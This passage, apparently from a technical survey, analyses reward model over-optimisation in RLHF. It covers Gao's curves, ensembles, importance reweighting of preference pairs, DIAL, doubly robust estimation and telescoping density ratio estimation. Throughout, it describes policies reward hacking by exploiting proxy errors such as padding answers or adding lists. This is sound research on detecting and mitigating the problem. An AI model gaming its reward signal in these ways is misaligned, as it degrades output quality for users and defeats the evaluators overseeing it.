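| 100% | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.63 |
| 75% | 65.6% | 73.2% | 0.62 |
| 50% | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.56 |
| 0% | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.31 |
| Gold ranking with compressed scores | 100% | 100% | 0.11 |

The reward model trained without labels on the policy's responses was 17 points less accurate on those responses than on UltraFeedback. Some of that drop is unrelated to coverage, since two responses from one policy are often similar and hard to rank. Comparing the reward models only on the policy's responses is fairer, and there, training with labels on those responses raised accuracy by 7 points. Razin and colleagues also found that reward models with high accuracy on UltraFeedback but low accuracy on the policy's responses tended to cause reward hacking.

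Eisenstein and colleagues provide similar evidence from human labels. They trained 25 reward models of each size on the same data, varying only the random seeds for pretraining and fine-tuning. The largest models' accuracy on held-out summaries had a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. But given 16 summaries, two models with different pretraining seeds ranked a different one first more than half the time. Agreement fell further as reinforcement learning changed the policy, especially under a weak KL penalty. Evidently, the labels determined the scores only on familiar responses.

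The last row of the table shows why accuracy alone does not make a good reward model. Razin and colleagues shrank the differences between the gold model's scores without changing their ranking. A policy trained on these perfectly accurate scores improved much more slowly than policies trained on several less accurate models, because the gradient shrinks when a reward model gives similar scores to the responses a policy usually generates. They prove that the time to reach a given gain is at least proportional to the reward variance raised to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance to an eighth doubles this lower bound.

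After one epoch, the policy's gain in gold reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. An average of variance and overall accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. These correlations come from only a few reward models, one of which Razin and colleagues built to be accurate but slow to optimise, so the negative sign means little. They also found that in long runs, inaccurate proxies made gold reward plateau earlier or fall.

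Ratio theory predicts part of this result, because compressing the score gaps has the same effect as raising β. The theory does not cover the speed of gradient training. In best-of-n sampling, which uses no gradients, a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

Raychev and colleagues also found that a more accurate judge can train a worse policy. Their reasoning judges agreed with the gold labels more often than their direct judges did, but the direct judges trained better policies in seven of eight settings. One reasoning judge trained a better policy at 79.2% accuracy than it did after further training raised its accuracy to 82.3%. The reasoning judges also had a different training objective from the direct judges, so reasoning itself may not explain the difference between them.

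### Why the curves are milder than the worst case

In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) state that the gap between optimising the true reward and optimising a proxy grows exponentially with the reward error and with 1/β, and suggest that this explains Gao's curves. But this exponential growth is the worst case and does not occur for every kind of error. When the error is independent of the true reward, for instance, both policies earn the same true reward at every β, so the gap is zero.

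The worst case occurs only if the largest errors fall on exactly the responses whose probability rises most, and there is no particular reason to expect this of a network trained on ordinary preferences. If the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, their average can rise at most in proportion to d. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that when the optimised reward is normally distributed, its gain is exactly proportional to d. Together these results explain why the early part of the measured curves is nearly straight.

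Smooth extrapolation can explain the later bend. In the earlier example, where longer answers help only up to a point and the proxy extends the trend for ever, the true reward changes by m − 0.2m² when the mean length shifts by m standard deviations. Since m is √2 times d, this equals

d(1.41 − 0.4d),

which is Gao's formula for best-of-n. The agreement doesn't show that length caused the bend, because any feature whose benefit levels off in this way would produce the same curve. Nor must every imperfect proxy produce a rise and a fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites an analysis in which the true reward can also improve steadily, decline from the start, or decline and then recover.

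Gradual policy updates may also help limit over-optimisation. PPO, the algorithm Gao and colleagues used, limits how far each step moves the policy from its recent version, and they found that this slowed the growth of KL and seemed to reduce over-optimisation. Monteiro Paes and colleagues measured the reward that different methods gain per nat of KL. PPO, DPO and GRPO, a newer reinforcement learning method, fell well short of the theoretical maximum, so they had not moved to the highest-scoring responses as efficiently as possible. But best-of-n came close to the maximum, and its over-optimisation curves are also mild. The structure of the errors is therefore a better general explanation than slow training.

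### Length, lists and biased labels

A reward model could also be exploitable without any shift away from its training data. If labellers overrate long answers, a reward model that reproduces their preferences perfectly will still encourage padding.

Biased labels cannot explain the falls in gold-model experiments, where the same model labels the training data and scores the final outputs. If that model gives long answers higher scores, length counts as true reward. The gold score can fall only because the proxy's scores differ from the gold model's. For the same reason, these experiments can't measure how much biased labels add to over-optimisation in practice.

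Eisenstein and colleagues' human-labelled dialogue data help to separate the two explanations. Lists appeared in about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses, but in roughly half of the policy's responses after reinforcement learning. The labels showed no overall preference for lists, so the reward models probably acquired one through the way they generalised. However, the percentages could also have been equal if labellers preferred lists on some questions and disliked them on others.

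In their summarisation data, the preferred summaries were slightly longer than the rejected ones, and reinforcement learning then doubled the average length. The preference for longer summaries came from the labels, but the final summaries were much longer than either group in the data.

Rafailov and colleagues tested the effect of length more directly by adding a length correction to DPO. Over-optimisation continued and may have worsened, so length was not the only feature the policies exploited. Smaller models relied more on length, which suggests that limited capacity leads a model to rely on simple features.

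They also trained small networks on an artificial task with a single preference pair. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to sequences absent from the data. This can happen without a spurious feature in the labels, because the loss constrained only the two sequences in the pair.

For human preferences, showing the original labellers the optimised policy's responses would settle the source of the error. It would be in the labels if the labellers still preferred the padded answers, and in the reward model's extrapolation if they rejected them.

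### Ensembles and uncertainty estimates

If reward models disagree where data are scarce, taking their disagreement into account might keep a policy away from those regions. Coste and colleagues trained five copies of a reward model with different seeds and combined their scores by taking the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Best-of-n showed no over-optimisation up to n = 12,500 with the minimum or the variance penalty, but the plain mean did over-optimise when labels were noisy. Under PPO, the minimum and the variance penalty also needed a KL penalty of 0.01 to prevent over-optimisation, while a single reward model needed a KL penalty of 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance.

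Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula,

−β log E[ e^(−r/β) ],

where the average runs over the scores r that the reward models give one response. A large β gives the mean and a small one the minimum. In between, the formula is roughly the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. If four models give a response 3 and the fifth gives it −1, the mean is 2.2 and the formula with β = 1 gives 0.54. If all five wrongly give it 3, every rule returns 3.

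Eisenstein and colleagues found that such shared mistakes were common. On summaries, best-of-n with a single large reward model beat the untuned policy 85.3% of the time. An ensemble with different fine-tuning seeds reached 87.3%, and one with different pretraining seeds reached 90%. But outputs still grew longer and contained more lists with the ensembles, because every member gave higher scores to both changes. Coste and colleagues got their more favourable results with a gold model and synthetic labels. They also trained their proxies for five passes through the data, so some of the error the ensemble removed may have been overfitting that stopping earlier would have prevented.

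Models trained on the same labels share errors for a simple reason. Where the data are missing, the labels do not determine the scores, and similar networks with similar pretraining fill the gap in similar ways. A new seed changes only part of this. For J models whose errors each have variance σ² and an average correlation ρ, Afrin and Shihab give the variance of the mean error as

σ² · [ 1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J ].

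If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five models removes 40% of the error variance, and no number of models can remove more than half. Monteiro Paes and colleagues likewise prove that a growing ensemble approaches the performance of the true reward only if its models' errors average out to zero.

Disagreement among the models also cannot reveal the error they share. If all the models give lists an undeserved bonus of 1, their scores are the same as they would be if lists deserved it. Afrin and Shihab therefore conclude that detecting a shared error requires outside evidence of quality or further assumptions.

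Later work has mostly reduced the computing resources that ensembles need. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes versions that put several output layers on one network, train small add-on modules, or average the weights of several models. It cites a comparison in which separate add-on modules resisted reward hacking better than separate output layers. This would be expected if ensemble members that share more of a network also share more of its errors. In *RewardUQ*'s tests, a reward model's size and initialisation had the largest effect on its accuracy and calibration.

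## Reweighting preference data to follow the changing policy

Developers can use a single reward model instead of an ensemble and refit it as the policy changes, giving more weight to the labelled pairs that the policy has become more likely to write. Statisticians call this covariate shift correction. The inputs here are pairs of responses, and the method assumes that people's preference between two responses doesn't depend on which policy wrote them.

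### When weights change the answer

*Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) showed that weighting only adds variance when the model is correct, because the unweighted fit already approaches the truth as the data grow. If the model is misspecified, weights change which approximation the fit approaches.

*Lecture 3* (Tian, 2024) gives a short proof of the first half. For any one input, the true probabilities have a lower expected loss than any other prediction, and the difference is a KL divergence. A correct model can match the true probabilities on every input at once, so the same parameters minimise the loss under every distribution of inputs.

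In the earlier example of answer length, the true reward was x − 0.2x² for standardised length x, and the best straight-line fit had a slope of 1. If the policy has shifted the mean length by m, reweighting the old data to match its responses changes the slope to 1 − 0.4m. This reaches zero at m = 2.5, where the mean true reward peaks. A policy trained on the refitted line would stop there, while the unweighted line would keep pushing it towards longer answers indefinitely. If the model had included an x² term, both fits would have recovered the true reward and the weights would only have added noise.

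Weighting therefore addresses one cause of over-optimisation. It helps when the reward model is too simple to be accurate everywhere, so that fitting some responses better means fitting others worse. It cannot supply labels for responses missing from the training data.

### A reward that depends on the sampling policy

Some human preferences fit no set of Bradley–Terry scores, however flexible the reward model. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) proves that, with unlimited data, the best Bradley–Terry fit to such preferences gives each response the correct average win rate against the policy that generated the pairs. It also proves that if this fit gets any individual pair wrong, fitting to pairs from some other policy with the same possible responses would have produced different score gaps.

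In the earlier example of cyclic preferences, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A 75% of the time, the three responses get equal scores when they are equally common. Suppose instead that the policy writes A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%.

| Response | Win rate against the policy | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 55% | 0.73 |
| B | 37.5% | 0 |
| C | 57.5% | 0.84 |

C now ranks first because it usually beats the most common response. A policy that optimises these scores will write more of C. Once C is common enough, a refitted model will rank B first, and a later refit will rank A first. Refitting keeps the reward model accurate on average for the current policy, but in this case the policy never converges. Munos and colleagues avoid the problem by training a model that takes both responses as input and looking for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time.

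### The cost in data

Weighting makes the fit depend on fewer examples. The usual measure of this loss is the effective sample size,

ESS = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i²,

which equals N when all N weights are the same and 1 when a single example has all the weight. In a large sample it is about N/(1 + χ²), where χ² is the chi-squared divergence of the target distribution from the training distribution. In the length example, 1 + χ² is 518 at m = 2.5, so 10,000 labelled responses would be worth about 19.

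Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, point out simple cases in which weighting fails. They also prove learning guarantees for unbounded weights if the average squared weight is finite. That average is 1 + χ², which also determines the effective sample size.

For preference pairs the cost is higher, because both responses in a pair have to stand in for the policy's. If two independent draws from μ supplied the responses y₁ and y₂, the weight is

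w(y₁, y₂) = [ π(y₁)/μ(y₁) ] × [ π(y₂)/μ(y₂) ].

The probability that people prefer y₁ appears in both the numerator and denominator of the density ratio, so it cancels. The KL divergence between the two distributions of pairs is twice that between the policies, and 1 + χ² for pairs is the square of its value for single responses. In the earlier three-response example of over-optimisation, 1 + χ² at β = 0.5 is 28.7 for single responses and 824 for pairs. A dataset of 100,000 pairs would have an effective sample size of about 120.

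The variance can make weighting look worse than it is, because it may come mostly from extremely rare examples with enormous weights. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, prove that when the log weight stays fairly close to its average under the target distribution, the number of samples needed is about

e^KL(target ‖ training distribution).

With many fewer samples, the weighted average of some function will probably be far from its true value. Rescaling the weights to add up to one doesn't change the threshold. They compare their rule with the variance rule using binomial distributions. Suppose a response consists of 100 independent yes-or-no choices, and the probability of yes is 0.5 under the training distribution and 0.7 under the policy. Their rule gives about 3,700 samples, and the variance rule gives 2.8 million.

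*Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (Sanz-Alonso, 2016) explains the exponential simply. If N weights add up to one, their KL divergence from equal weights is at most log N. N samples therefore can't represent a target distribution whose divergence from the sampling distribution is much more than log N nats. The paper suggests a matching measure of effective sample size, N divided by the exponential of the weights' divergence. For the 100,000 pairs in the three-response example, it is about 2,000.

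The table below applies both rules to preference pairs, with an optimal policy for normally distributed scores.

| KL of the policy from μ (nats) | Pairs needed, KL rule | Pairs needed, variance rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 55 |
| 3 | 400 | 160,000 |
| 5 | 22,000 | 485 million |
| 10 | 485 million | 2 × 10¹⁷ |

At 10 nats even the more generous rule calls for about 500 million pairs, and real datasets contain perhaps a few hundred thousand.

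The KL rule is also only a rough threshold. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact condition: the weighted estimate becomes reliable if and only if the weight of a typical draw from the target is small compared with the number of samples. The paper is about the probability of rare events, but its result covers ordinary weighting as the case where the event is certain. For the policy at 10 nats, the log weight of a pair has a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 6.3 under the policy. With e²⁰ samples, half of the policy's pairs have a weight above the sample size, and the sample will on average contain less than one such pair. For 98% of the policy's pairs to have weights below the sample size, the sample would need about 150 trillion pairs.

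Weighting reduces the effective sample size much less for best-of-n sampling, because the density ratio can't exceed n. For best-of-16, 100,000 pairs would still have an effective sample size of about 1,500 by the variance rule, provided the labelled responses came from the reference policy.

The effective sample size can also be misleading when a developer computes it from the data. In the three-response example, a set of 100 pairs has a 13% chance of containing no C. The remaining weights are then fairly even, and the formula gives an effective sample size of about 32, even though the sample contains no information about C, which the policy writes more than half the time.

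A language model computes the exact probability of any given response, so developers who know which model wrote the labelled responses can calculate every weight without estimating the ratio. This avoids the density chasm and training-loss hacking, but the variance remains because it doesn't come from estimating the ratio.

### Off-policy corrected reward modelling

Ackermann and colleagues regard over-optimisation as covariate shift under misspecification, so they apply these weights to reward models. Refitting the reward model after every policy update would be ideal but takes too much computation, so the method works in stages.

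1. Train a reward model on labelled pairs from the supervised model.
2. Train the policy against it with PPO, for 100,000 responses in most experiments.
3. Compute the weight of every labelled pair under the new policy, and retrain the reward model on the same labels with those weights.
4. Continue training the policy against the new reward model. Measure the KL penalty from the current policy instead of the original one, and reset the optimiser and PPO's value network, which predicts rewards.
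5. Repeat steps 3 and 4.

Their error bound is for the loss on the current policy's pairs. With probability at least 1 − δ, the refitted model's loss exceeds the lowest possible loss for a model of its kind by at most

W · [ 4R + C√( (2/N) · log(2/δ) ) ],

where W is the largest weight, R measures how flexible the reward model is, C is the largest possible loss and N is the number of pairs. The bound shrinks to zero as the data grow, so the method is consistent. But W multiplies everything. With the 278,496 pairs in their experiments and 95% confidence, the second term alone exceeds C once W passes 194, and the bound then guarantees nothing.

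They first tested the method on a problem with two-dimensional actions instead of text. The reward function had many peaks, and the reward model had only four hidden units, so it was badly misspecified. Ordinary PPO improved the true reward for a while and then made it worse. With unmodified weights, the method came close to the best possible policy in three stages. Shimodaira's theory predicts that weights will help when the model is misspecified, as it was here, and in two dimensions the variance is manageable.

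The language-model experiments used a gold reward model with 8 billion parameters and measured the win rate, which is how often that model scored the policy's response above a reference answer. On summarisation with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, the win rate rose from 62.9% with PPO to 71.4% with two stages and 73.6% with three, averaged over three random seeds. It rose from 80.5% to 89.6% for Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters and from 64.9% to 79.8% for Pythia with 6.9 billion, each with one seed. Gains on a chatbot task were smaller, about 3 or 4 points. When GPT-4.1 nano replaced the gold model as both labeller and judge, the win rate on summaries rose from 57.0% to 70.4%. In a run of about 11 hours, the extra steps were computing the weights, which took about 10 minutes, and retraining the reward model, which took 42.

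### How much the weights contribute

These gains are substantial, but the weights in the language experiments were almost equal. To control the variance, Ackermann and colleagues raised each weight to the power η = 0.001, a technique called flattening, which Shimodaira also proposed. This turns a log weight of 100 into a factor of e^0.1, or about 1.1. The main experiments also used relative weights, which capped each weight at 10 before flattening. Flattening reduces 10 to about 1.002, so no pair could gain more than about 0.2% in weight. Pairs could lose more, since a log weight of −100 gives a factor of about 0.9.

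Flattening also changes the distribution that the weighted data represent. Without the cap, weights of (π/μ)^η make the data represent a distribution proportional to μ^(1−η) · π^η. If π is an optimal policy with a KL penalty of β and μ is its reference, this distribution is the optimal policy with a penalty of β/η, which is 1,000 times as strong. For normally distributed scores, the KL divergence falls with the square of the penalty, so if π were 40 nats from the training distribution, the weighted data would represent a distribution only 0.00004 nats from it. The reward model would effectively be fitted to the original data.

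Ackermann and colleagues suggest that an exponent of η = 0.001 approximately takes the geometric mean of the ratios for individual tokens, since each chatbot response had 106 tokens. But a pair has 212 tokens, so the geometric mean would need an exponent of about 0.005, and their smaller exponent makes the weights flatter than the geometric mean would.

The paper tests some parts of the method separately, on summarisation with one seed.

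| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with the value network and optimiser reset | 60.0% |
| PPO with the KL reference moved | 67.5% |
| Full method, two stages | 68.6% |
| Full method, three stages | 71.7% |

Moving the KL reference, with the original reward model and no weights, gives 7.9 of the 12.1 points that the full method gains in three stages, and most of the gain in two stages. Ackermann and colleagues say they move the reference because the reweighted model is accurate near the current policy, but the move helps almost as much without reweighting. It helps partly because it weakens the overall KL constraint, although lowering β in ordinary PPO did not do as well.

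That leaves 1 to 4 points for the retrained reward model. Random variation could produce a difference of that size, since win rates in the main experiment had standard deviations of 2 to 3 points across seeds. Retraining could also help without the weights, because a policy learns to exploit the particular errors of one reward model, and a new training run may not reproduce all of them, as the ensemble experiments suggest. To isolate the effect of the weights, the experiments would also need a run that moves the KL reference and retrains the reward model with equal weights.

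A test of different exponents η comes closest to filling this gap. Without relative weights, the win rate after two stages was 74.3% at η = 0.001, 70.0% at 0.003, 74.3% at 0.01 and 72.2% at 0.03, against 64.4% for PPO. At η = 0.03, a log weight of 100 becomes a factor of 20, so the weights in that run were far from equal. If the weights caused the gain, one would expect the win rate to follow some pattern as they get stronger, but it doesn't. The method as a whole seems to work, but the evidence that importance weighting is the reason is weak.

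The paper also compares its method with WPO, which weights the DPO loss by the policy's probability for each response instead of by the density ratio. Ackermann and colleagues show that this weighting corrects the shift only if the model that wrote the data gave every response the same probability. WPO beat plain DPO in three of the six comparisons and lost in the other three.

### Weights that fade during training

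Very unequal weights can also have little lasting effect on a flexible network. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks with weights that favoured one class over another by up to 256 to 1. The weights had a large effect early in training, but after enough passes through the data, most of the weighted networks were indistinguishable from unweighted ones. L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, restored some of the effect, but dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not.

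The separability argument for overconfident scores explains why. A network that can fit every label doesn't have to get some labels wrong to get others right. If a reward model memorises a pair, the earlier formula for the growth of the score gap shows that multiplying the pair's weight by 256 has the same effect as training on it 256 times as long.

| Training time t | Gap with weight 1 | Gap with weight 256 |
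|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 19.4 |

The heavier weight adds about 5.5 to the gap at either time, but the gap keeps growing, so the relative difference shrinks. Both models rank the pair the same way throughout. A flattened weight of 1.1 would add about 0.1.

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, gave a formal account based on margins, the distances from the training examples to the boundary that separates them. In the long run, gradient descent on separable data tends towards the boundary with the largest margin whatever the weights are, though the weights can affect how quickly it gets there. According to *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024), the effect of weights on generalisation after a finite number of steps depends on how they change the margin and how well they balance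 the two distributions.

Developers who train a reward model for a single pass over the data stop while the weights still affect it, so the fading of that effect is probably a smaller problem for them than variance. But fading does narrow the cases where weighting can help, because weights are unnecessary if the model can represent the true preferences and eventually stop having an effect if it memorises its labels.

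### Making old and new responses look alike

Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, introduce DIAL, which trains on labelled pairs from one source and unlabelled responses from another without using density ratios. A small critic network uses the language model's internal representation of each response to distinguish the two sources. The language model learns to fit the preference labels while making the representations from the two sources indistinguishable. The critic estimates the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. Unlike the KL divergence, this distance can be finite when the distributions have no outcomes in common.

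The theorem bounds the reward model's error on the new responses by its error on the labelled ones plus K/2 times the Wasserstein distance between the two sets, where K limits how fast the score can change. It also needs an assumption about people's preferences. If those preferences reversed between two sets of nearly identical responses, the distance would be tiny, but a model that was right on the first set would be wrong on the second.

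DIAL worked well when the sources differed in ways unrelated to quality. With English labels and unlabelled responses in Korean, Thai or Chinese, average accuracy rose from 62% to 66%, matching the accuracy of a model trained on labels in those languages. DIAL transferred less well from short fragments of student essays to whole essays. The correlation with human scores rose from 0.52 to 0.58, while a model trained on labelled essays reached 0.86.

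Wu and Choudhury also used DIAL to update a reward model during PPO. After each pass, they sampled responses from the policy and adapted the reward model to them without new labels. The prompts were questions that sound harmful. The policy should answer some and refuse others, so the true reward was whether it decided correctly. The policy improved faster and did better on held-out prompts than it did with a fixed reward model.

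The risk is that optimisation changes the quality of the responses as well as their style. In the three-response example, A, B and C have probabilities of 0.59, 0.40 and 0.01 in the training data and 0.08, 0.39 and 0.53 under the policy at β = 0.5. A network could make the two distributions look almost identical by representing A and C in the same way, since their combined probability is 0.60 in the training data and 0.61 under the policy. C would then get roughly A's score, which is close to C's true reward and far more accurate than the mistaken score of 3. This improvement is luck, because if C had been the best response, giving it the same representation as A would have hidden its quality, and the unlabelled responses contain no evidence about which case applies.

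### Combining a preference model with weights

Another approach uses weights only to correct a model's predictions. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, estimate how often a policy's responses would beat the reference policy's. They start with a preference model g, which predicts the probability that one response beats another, and average its predictions over new responses from the policy paired with old ones from the data. To this they add a correction from the labelled pairs, the average of

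½ · [ w(y₁) − w(y₂) ] · [ z − g(y₁, y₂) ],

where w = π/π_ref, and z is 1 if y₁ won and 0 if it lost. If g is right, the correction averages zero. If g is wrong but the weights are right, the correction removes the error. The estimate therefore converges to the truth if either part is correct, which statisticians call double robustness.

Each term contains the ratio for one response instead of the product of two, because only one side of the comparison has to come from the new policy. The KL rule then gives about 22,000 samples for a policy 10 nats away, instead of 485 million. The method needs fewer samples because it estimates a win rate against the reference policy. It doesn't produce a reward model that is accurate on pairs where both responses come from the new policy.

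A good preference model lowers the variance further, but it can't remove the noise in the labels. If labellers agree with the majority 73% of the time on every pair, the variance of the correction is about 0.1 · χ²/N even when g is perfect. For an optimal policy 5 nats away with normally distributed scores, estimating the win rate with a standard error of 5 percentage points would take about 870,000 pairs. Xu and colleagues clip large weights to reduce the variance, and list high variance as a limitation when the two policies differ greatly.

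They tested the estimator on film reviews, where they could calculate the policy's true win rate, 68.1%. When the preference model and the reference policy were both correct, the error was close to zero at 1,500 pairs. The estimates were still fairly accurate with a random preference model or the wrong reference policy, but with both wrong the error barely fell beyond 800 pairs. They then trained policies to maximise the estimate. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, these policies beat both PPO and DPO on summaries. On dialogue, a version that used the same reward model as PPO beat PPO 57% of the time but only matched DPO.

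In the summarisation test, the responses came from various models, so Xu and colleagues had to use a separate model as an approximate reference policy, which made the weights inexact. Developers who reuse public preference data face the same problem. New labels on the policy's own responses would make weights unnecessary, but every round would require more labelling.

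## Bridging large gaps with intermediate distributions

When two distributions are too far apart to compare directly, statisticians can define intermediate distributions between them and compare only neighbouring ones. Developers do something partly similar when they collect new preference labels as the policy changes.

### Telescoping estimation

Rhodes and colleagues proposed telescoping estimation as a way across the density chasm. It rests on the identity

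p₀/p_m = (p₀/p₁) × (p₁/p₂) × … × (p_(m−1)/p_m),

where p₀ is the numerator distribution p, p_m is the denominator distribution q, and the others lie between them. The method has three steps.

1. Build the intermediate datasets. Pair each sample x₀ from p with a random sample x_m from q and mix them as x_k = √(1 − α_k²)·x₀ + α_k·x_m, with α_k rising from 0 to 1. For discrete data, take some coordinates from one sample and the rest from the other.
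2. Train a classifier to tell each dataset from the next, and convert its odds into a ratio.
3. Multiply the ratios, or add their logs.

Mixing can bridge the two 160-dimensional normal distributions that are 20 nats apart by moving the mean from p's to q's in ten equal steps. The best classifier for p and q is almost never wrong, but the best classifier for two neighbouring distributions is wrong 38% of the time. Far more of the examples therefore help to determine the scale of the log ratio.

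On the one-dimensional problem, the chain did better with 100 samples than direct estimation did with 100,000. This advantage carried over to high dimensions. On the normal distributions with correlated pairs of coordinates, the chain recovered divergences of up to 80 nats in 320 dimensions.

The chain helps more when the gap is large. Rhodes and colleagues also modelled images of handwritten digits by multiplying a known noise density by an estimated ratio. With simple Gaussian noise, the chain reduced the model's code length from about 2.0 bits per pixel to 1.35. When the noise distribution already resembled the digits, the chain and the single ratio both reached about 1.1 bits per pixel.

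### The shift inside the chain

Each classifier in the chain trains on two neighbouring datasets, but estimating p/q at a point x requires every classifier's output at x. In the ten-step example, a typical draw from p lies 5.7 standard deviations from the centre of the nearer of the two datasets that the last classifier trained on. Each classifier's log ratio averages 0.2 nats over samples from its own numerator distribution, so the ten averages add up to 2 nats. The other 18 of the 20 nats appear only when the classifiers are applied to draws from p, mostly far from their training data.

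Rhodes and colleagues noticed this mismatch but did not find it a problem in their experiments. They suggested that sharing most of one network among the classifiers helped each of them to generalise. Srivastava, Han, Rhodes and colleagues showed that the mismatch can be a problem in *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy using Multinomial Logistic Regression* (2023). They put three intermediate distributions between two narrow normal distributions, p and q. Each of the four classifiers was accurate on its own training distribution but wrong on samples from p and q, and the product of their estimated ratios was also wrong on those samples.

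Their alternative trains one classifier to sort samples from p, q and all the intermediate distributions into separate classes. The classifier computes a score h_i(x) for each class. With equal class sizes, the best scores make e^(h_i(x)) proportional to the density of class i at x, so

log[ p(x)/q(x) ] = h_p(x) − h_q(x).

Every score now trains on samples from every distribution. The intermediate distributions do not have to form a chain. A single broad distribution that overlaps both p and q can be enough. The table gives estimates of the KL divergence in nats.

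| Problem | True value | Single classifier | Telescoping | Multinomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 dimension | 200 | 22 | 136 | 203 |
| 1 dimension, wider gap | 356 | 20 | 208 | 360 |
| 40 dimensions, different means | 100 | 29 | 34 | 120 |
| 320 dimensions, equal means | 80 | 23 | 73 | 88 |
| 320 dimensions, different means | 240 | 25 | 100 | 217 |

Srivastava and colleagues argue that their formula avoids distribution shift because it holds wherever any of the distributions has nonzero probability. This is true of the best possible classifier, but a single binary classifier with unlimited data and a flexible model would also give the correct ratio on every sample from p and q. The method's advantage must therefore come from how it behaves with limited data.

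Much of the method's accuracy comes from the assumed shape of the ratio. The researchers used quadratic scores, and the log ratio of two normal distributions is exactly quadratic. In one dimension, the results were about the same with 1,000 samples as with 100,000, although McAllester and Stratos's limit rules out certifying such large divergences from so few samples without assumptions about the distributions. The method stayed within about 10% of the truth when they replaced the normal distributions with heavier-tailed ones, so it tolerates some error in the assumed shape. But nobody knows a comparably simple form for human preferences over text.

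### Continuous paths and flows

A longer chain makes each comparison easier but needs more classifiers. Choi, Meng and colleagues (2022), in *Density Ratio Estimation via Infinitesimal Classification*, took the number of links to infinity. The distribution p_t then changes smoothly as t goes from 0 to 1, and the sum of log ratios becomes an integral:

log[ p₁(x)/p₀(x) ] = ∫₀¹ ∂/∂t log p_t(x) dt.

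A single network learns the rate of change inside the integral, and a standard numerical routine computes the integral. The shift remains, because the network trains at time t on samples from p_t but has to be accurate at the same x for every t. Choi and colleagues reduce it by also learning how log p_t changes with x. The integral can then follow a path that varies x as well as t, passing through points that are likely under the intermediate distributions.

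Later work mostly changes the path or reduces the computation needed to integrate along it. *Diffusion Secant Alignment for Score-Based Density Ratio Estimation* (2025) describes paths stabilised with added noise. *A Minimum Variance Path Principle for Accurate and Stable Score-Based Density Ratio* (2026) points out that the usual training loss omits a path-dependent term, so the choice of path matters. *One-Step Score-Based Density Ratio Estimation* (2026) approximates the integral in a single step.

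*Flow-Based Density Ratio Estimation for Intractable Distributions with Applications in Genomics* estimates the ratio with two flow models instead of a path between p and q. One model turns noise into samples of p, and the other turns the same noise into samples of q. The two distributions are identical at the noise end, so their log ratio there is zero. The method follows a data point back to the noise and adds up the changes in the log ratio along the way.

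On correlated normal distributions in 320 dimensions, with 100,000 samples from each, a classifier's estimate of the divergence was off by 27 nats, and two continuous-path methods were off by 2.2 and 3.6 nats. The flow method was off by 1.2 nats with noise added to its training paths and by 21 nats without it. This sensitivity is worrying for applications where the true divergence is unknown.

### Checking overlap before estimating

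Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support*, recommend checking how well p and q overlap before estimating anything. If the overlap is thin, a chain of intermediate distributions or a cap on large weights may help. But if q can never produce some of p's outcomes, the data can at best support bounds on the quantity of interest, and using these methods anyway gives a stable estimate that the data don't justify.

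One measure of the gap between two distributions is the overlap coefficient, the integral of the smaller of the two densities at each point. It is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions that do not overlap. It also equals twice the error rate of the best possible classifier on equal numbers of samples from each, so twice any classifier's error rate on fresh data gives an upper limit. In the 160-dimensional example, the coefficient is 0.0016 for p and q and 0.75 for neighbouring distributions in the ten-step chain.

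Chemists who calculate free energies have long used chains of this kind, and they first check the overlap between neighbouring distributions. That check suits their problem because they need only one number from each link and can average it over the link's own samples. When estimating a density ratio at a particular x, one should also check how typical x is of each link's training samples, because x can be far from most of the data in the chain even when every pair of neighbours overlaps well.

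### The parallel with fresh preference labels

Suppose a policy moves 10 nats from the training distribution by optimising normally distributed scores. The worst-case multiplier on the reward model's RMS error is then about 22,000. If the policy instead covers the same distance in four equal steps, with new labels and a new reward model at each stop, each step is only 0.6 nats and the multiplier is 1.9. Even if splitting the labels across four rounds doubled each model's RMS error, the bound would fall from 22,000 to 3.7 times the original error.

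The parallel is imperfect in three ways. First, labeling takes more work for reward models. In ratio estimation, a computer makes the intermediate samples by mixing existing ones and records which dataset each came from. A policy can also generate responses easily, but somebody has to compare them.

The second is that a statistician has samples from both ends before building the chain, while a developer doesn't know where the policy will end up. A mistake in the first reward model also affects which responses people label in the second round.

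The estimates also combine differently. Each link of a telescoping chain estimates a different ratio, and multiplying these estimates gives the overall ratio. Successive reward models all estimate the same true reward, so developers usually keep the newest or train one model on the pooled labels. Pooling is closer to the multinomial method, which also trains one model on samples from all along the path.

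Something does multiply if each round measures its KL penalty from the previous policy. With exact optimisation, the policy after K rounds satisfies

log(π_K/π_0) = (r₁ + … + r_K)/β + a constant for each prompt,

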